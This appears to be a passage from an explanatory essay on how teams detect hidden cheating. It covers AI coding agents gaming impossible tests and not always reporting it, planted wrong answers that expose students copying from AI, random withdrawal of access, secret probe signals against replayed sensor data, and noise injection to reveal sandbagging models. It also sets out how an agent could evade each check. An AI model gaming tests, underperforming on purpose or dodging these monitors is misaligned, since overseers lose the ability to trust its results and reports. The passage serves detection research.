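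The agents cheated in 1,700 of 2,640 attempts (64%). They changed the test file in only eight of these, and otherwise wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test wanted. They weren't short of skill, because in 99% of the cheating attempts the code also passed the four correct tests. Threatening to shut the agent down made little difference. The version of the model mattered far more:

| Family | Version from April to July 2026 | Cheating | Latest version tested | Cheating |
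| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Sonnet 5 | 80% | Haiku 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% |
| Gemini | 3.6 Flash | 100% | 4 Argon | 13% |
| Qwen | 3.7 Plus | 68% | 3.8 Max | 17% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 67% | V4.1 Flash | 43% |
| Kimi | K3 | 95% | K3.1 Pro | 90% |

A team can't assume that a new version will behave like the previous one, so it has to repeat the test after every upgrade. Repeating it is cheap, since 2,220 of the attempts cost $122 in total. But if the 60 attempts are independent, a version that never cheats in them could still have a true cheating rate of up to 4.9%, at 95% confidence.

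### What a pass leaves open

Ozer and colleagues say that their measure identifies "rule-breaking behavior, not intent". They also told agents that the task would be accepted only when all the tests passed, so an agent might reasonably have concluded that the user cared most about the tests. ImpossibleBench's stricter instructions weaken that excuse. Even there, some agents justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility" with older software, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a pretext or a misunderstanding.

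A pass also doesn't show that the agent hid anything. An automatic search for words such as "contradict" found that 19% of the final reports from cheating attempts mentioned the conflict to the user. Ozer and colleagues raised the estimate to about 51% (95% confidence interval 38% to 65%) after a person read a sample of the reports. Kimi K3 cheated in 95% of its attempts and mentioned the conflict in at least 67%, so it must have done both in more than 60%. An agent that breaks a rule and says so has not made a hidden intervention, so someone has to read the reports to count only the hidden ones.

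The software team could add a test with a deliberately wrong expected answer to its nightly check. The test should fail every night, so a single pass would mean that someone had tailored the program to it, changed the test or altered the log. This is much quicker than waiting for fifty passes in a row. The main risk is that an agent may damage the program to satisfy the test, so the team should run the test on a separate copy of the program. A wrong test could also mislead an honest colleague who doesn't know it is there.

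An agent that recognises the trap can leave the impossible test failing and cheat elsewhere. Ozer and colleagues warn that newer models may do this, so part of the fall in their table may reflect better recognition of tests. An agent that only repairs real faults will also leave the impossible test failing.

The team could cover that case by planting a fault. On randomly chosen nights, it could break a copy of the program in a way it knows will make the check fail. If the check passes, someone has repaired the fault or falsified the record. A colleague who fixes the fault in good faith would cause a false alarm. An agent could also avoid detection by repairing only faults it had seen arise in ordinary work.

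### Planted answers

Wrong answers can also reveal help with work that a person is supposed to do alone. A perfect exam score may just mean that the student is good, so in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) look for particular mistakes instead. They subtly change the pictures in multiple-choice questions to steer AI models toward a wrong answer that the teacher has secretly chosen. A student who copies an AI's answers throughout the assignment will repeat many of these mistakes.

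For each question, p is the probability that the AI gives the planted answer and q is the probability that an honest student does. Y is 1 if the student chose the planted answer and 0 otherwise. The evidence of copying is the sum

L = Σ [Y × ln(p/q) + (1 − Y) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Suppose that on each of five questions, a copier gives the planted answer with probability p = 0.9 and an honest student does with probability q = 0.1. Each planted answer adds ln 9, or about 2.20, to a student's score, and any other answer subtracts the same amount. A student who gives four planted answers scores 4 ln 9 − ln 9, or about 6.59, which is a likelihood ratio of 729. If 1% of students copy, the odds that this student copied are 729/99, or about 7.4 to 1. An alarm set at four or more planted answers would catch 92% of copiers and flag about one honest student in 2,200.

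Braun and colleagues built a 20-question assignment to detect copying from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. They calculate that it would catch at least 95% of students who copied from any of the three, and flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. They measured the assistants' answers by querying each assistant 30 times about each selected question, but did not measure honest students' answers. Instead, five researchers estimated how often honest students would choose each answer, and the calculation uses the highest estimate.

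The result depends heavily on those estimates. If honest students chose each planted answer half the time, the false positive rate would rise to about 2%. With one copier in 100 students, the share of alarms that are correct would then fall from at least 93% to about 32%. The calculation also assumes that an honest student's matches on different questions are independent, which may not be true if several wrong answers reflect the same misconception.

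Choosing the planted answers at random could avoid the need for these estimates. Suppose each of 20 questions has three wrong answers, and the teacher randomly picks one of them to plant. An honest student doesn't know which one was picked, so the chance of a match is at most one in three, however tempting some of the wrong answers are. The probability of 14 or more matches is then at most about 1 in 1,100. A student who copies from an AI that gives the planted answer 90% of the time would almost always reach 14.

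Braun and colleagues describe a test of this kind but couldn't use it for their results. They drew the planted answers at random but then kept questions according to how well the steering had worked. The remaining answers were no longer a random selection, and an answer that fools an AI may also tempt students.

Keeping every question would restore the guarantee but leave too little evidence. On questions the assistants had answered correctly before the change, steering produced the planted answer only 1.9% to 8.2% of the time on average, depending on the question set. Another solution is to find several wrong answers that work for each question, then draw one at random. If just two work, an honest student could match the drawn answer half the time, so the test would need more questions.

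The low success rate means that the assignments take a lot of work to prepare. The researchers started with 300 candidate questions. The teacher also has to repeat the measurements whenever the AI model or its image processing changes. The assignment worked fairly well for detecting copying from Gemini 3 Flash, even though the researchers had not designed it for that model. But to catch 95% of students copying from GPT-5.4, it would have to flag about 26% of honest students.

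The method is meant to catch people who copy blindly through most of an assignment, not those who use AI for a few questions or check its answers. An agent that knew about the planted answers could ask several unrelated models and distrust any answer they disagreed on.

### Random withdrawal

If the team suspects a particular agent, such as one with access to the team's code, the team can switch off that access on randomly chosen nights and compare the results. If the agent has no effect, the nightly check should fail about as often with the access as without it. The team doesn't need to know beforehand how often the check would fail without hidden help, and the comparison works even if the agent was already helping when the records began.

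Suppose the check honestly fails 10% of the time and the agent repairs every failure. Over 200 nights, the team switches the access off on 100. It should see about ten failures, all on nights when the agent was locked out. If access made no difference, the probability that ten failures would all fall on those nights is

(100 × 99 × … × 91) / (200 × 199 × … × 191) ≈ 0.00077

or about 1 in 1,300. This holds even if failures come in clusters or the team's tools improve along the way, because the random choice of nights takes no account of either.

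A team that can't spare the agent for 100 nights could withdraw it on 30 nights out of 300. It should see about three failures, and the probability that all three would fall on those 30 nights by chance is about 1 in 1,100. The team waits longer but loses much less of the agent's ordinary work. Under either plan, it has slightly better than an even chance of seeing enough failures to make a coincidence this unlikely, so it may have to continue for some time. If the check would fail only 1% of the time without hidden help, the whole process takes about ten times as long.

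The comparison can miss an agent whose help lasts. A fault repaired on Monday stays repaired on Tuesday, when the agent has no access, so nights with and without access look equally good. The team can reduce this problem by starting each night from a clean copy of the program, or by withdrawing access for weeks at a time, although longer periods allow fewer independent comparisons.

A real difference may also have an innocent cause. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the test files cut cheating to nearly zero but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, because reading tests is a legitimate way to understand a program. Switching off access can also break something by accident. The comparison shows that access affects the results, but the team still has to find out what the agent did and whether the agent reported it.

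An agent that notices its access being interrupted could stop helping, make lasting repairs in advance or find another way in. It can't adjust to the schedule if it doesn't know which nights its access will be cut. To make nights with access look like nights without it, the agent would have to let the check fail as often as the check would fail without help.

Withdrawing access can also produce evidence separate from the results, because the access logs may record attempts to use the closed route. The alerts reported in OpenAI's July 2026 Hugging Face incident concerned network and identity activity, not scores.

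### Secret probe signals

Copied data are harder to detect. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli describes an intruder who records a factory's sensor readings while everything is normal, then plays them back while interfering with the equipment. He compares this to burglars who replay an old security video. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* that if the factory normally runs in a steady state, the replayed readings have exactly the same statistics as real ones. A test on the readings alone may then find no difference.

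Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues recommend active detection against such intruders, which means altering the system to expose them. The operator adds a small, secret random signal to the commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. If an intruder replays old recordings, the readings won't respond to the new signal.

For a single sensor, the test that Liu and colleagues use becomes

g = (y − φ)² / W − y² / (W + U)

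Here y is the reading's distance from its usual average, and φ is the response the operator expects from the recent signals. W is the ordinary variance of the readings, and U is the variance the signals add. A high g suggests a replay, and the operator sets the alarm level according to how many false alarms are tolerable.

For example, an oven's temperature might normally vary with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The operator adds random nudges that should raise or lower each reading by half a degree, so W is 1 and U is 0.25. A reading of 0.6 after an upward nudge gives g = −0.28, which fits a genuine response. The same reading after a downward nudge gives g = 0.92, which fits a replay better.

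One reading is weak evidence, so the operator has to combine many. After 50 upward and 50 downward nudges, the two groups of genuine readings should differ by 1 degree on average, while replayed readings should show no difference. If the readings are independent and the operator raises an alarm when the difference is below half a degree, about 0.6% of genuine sets will trigger it and about 1.3% of replays will go undetected.

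The nudges make the oven less steady. In the example, they raise the standard deviation of the temperature by 12%. Halving them would cut the added variance to a quarter, but the operator would need about four times as many readings, by the same arithmetic that produces the square-root limit on hidden help. Sinopoli describes this as a choice between slower detection and worse performance. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014), Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli also trade control performance for detection and support their theory with simulations.

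The operator knows the secret signal exactly but must also know how the oven responds to it. A worn heater that responds weakly could cause a false alarm. Liu and colleagues let the system learn its own response while it runs, which helps when nobody has an accurate model. But this means relying on an estimated null model again, and an agent already falsifying the readings could corrupt that estimate.

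The random signal must stay secret. Satchidanandan and Kumar show in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems* that a dishonest sensor that doesn't know the signal can't distort its readings much without being caught. An AI agent that could read the commands as well as the sensor data could calculate the expected response and add it to the old recording. The operator would therefore have to generate and store the signal where the agent can't reach it.

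*A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli, examines whether randomly lost commands, used as part of a probe, can help to expose false readings. The design is related to random withdrawal, but it interrupts the operator's commands rather than the suspect's access.

A probe might also reveal an agent that improves the oven without falsifying anything. If the agent secretly corrects every deviation, it should counteract the nudges too, so the temperature will respond less than expected. The operator would then have to work out whether the cause was the agent, a replay or the worn heater.

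### Adding noise to a model

An agent can also hide its abilities, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it submitted a worse answer to look less suspicious. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues looked for it by adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The noise shouldn't make a model that isn't sandbagging much better, but in one that is, it may disrupt whatever is holding performance back before it destroys the underlying ability.

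The researchers increased the noise in 100 steps, repeated the process with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise. When they told the model Phi-3-medium to do badly on school science questions, this ratio was 10.3, compared with 1.03 when they told it to do well. Most differences were much smaller. For the smaller Llama model on a test of hazardous knowledge, the ratio was 1.18 with the instruction to do badly and 1.07 with the instruction to do well.

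In a more realistic trial, Mistral Large underperformed after reading a note that a high score would prevent its release, although nobody had told it to do badly. Noise raised its score on 30 mathematics problems from 67% to 100%.

Honest models often improved slightly too, in one case by 14%. This is to be expected, because Tice and colleagues picked the best of about 500 noisy versions, and some of those would score well by luck. A simple classifier based on the ratios was still right about 96% of the time on models left out of its training data.

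A later test, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was much less encouraging. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team first used transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones.

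The researchers tried noise after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The ratio averaged 1.094 (spread 0.116) on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 (spread 0.076) where they didn't. If those spreads are standard deviations and the ratios roughly follow bell curves, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest cases would catch only about 28% of the sandbagging ones.

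The sandbaggers in this test were harder to expose because their makers had trained them to underperform. One had learned to imitate the answers of a weaker model and made no obviously deliberate mistakes. The noise method also needs access to the model's weights, which customers of a commercial AI service usually don't have. Running hundreds of noisy versions requires a lot of computing power, especially for tasks that take an agent hours.

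Further training worked better than noise. After Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbaggers on a single correct example from a test, both recovered their full performance on that test. But the same training raised one honest model's score on a science test by ten percentage points, and the investigators continued to suspect that model. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training mainly for removing sandbagging. An evaluator who uses it gets a better measure of what the model can do, but may never learn whether the earlier low score was deliberate.
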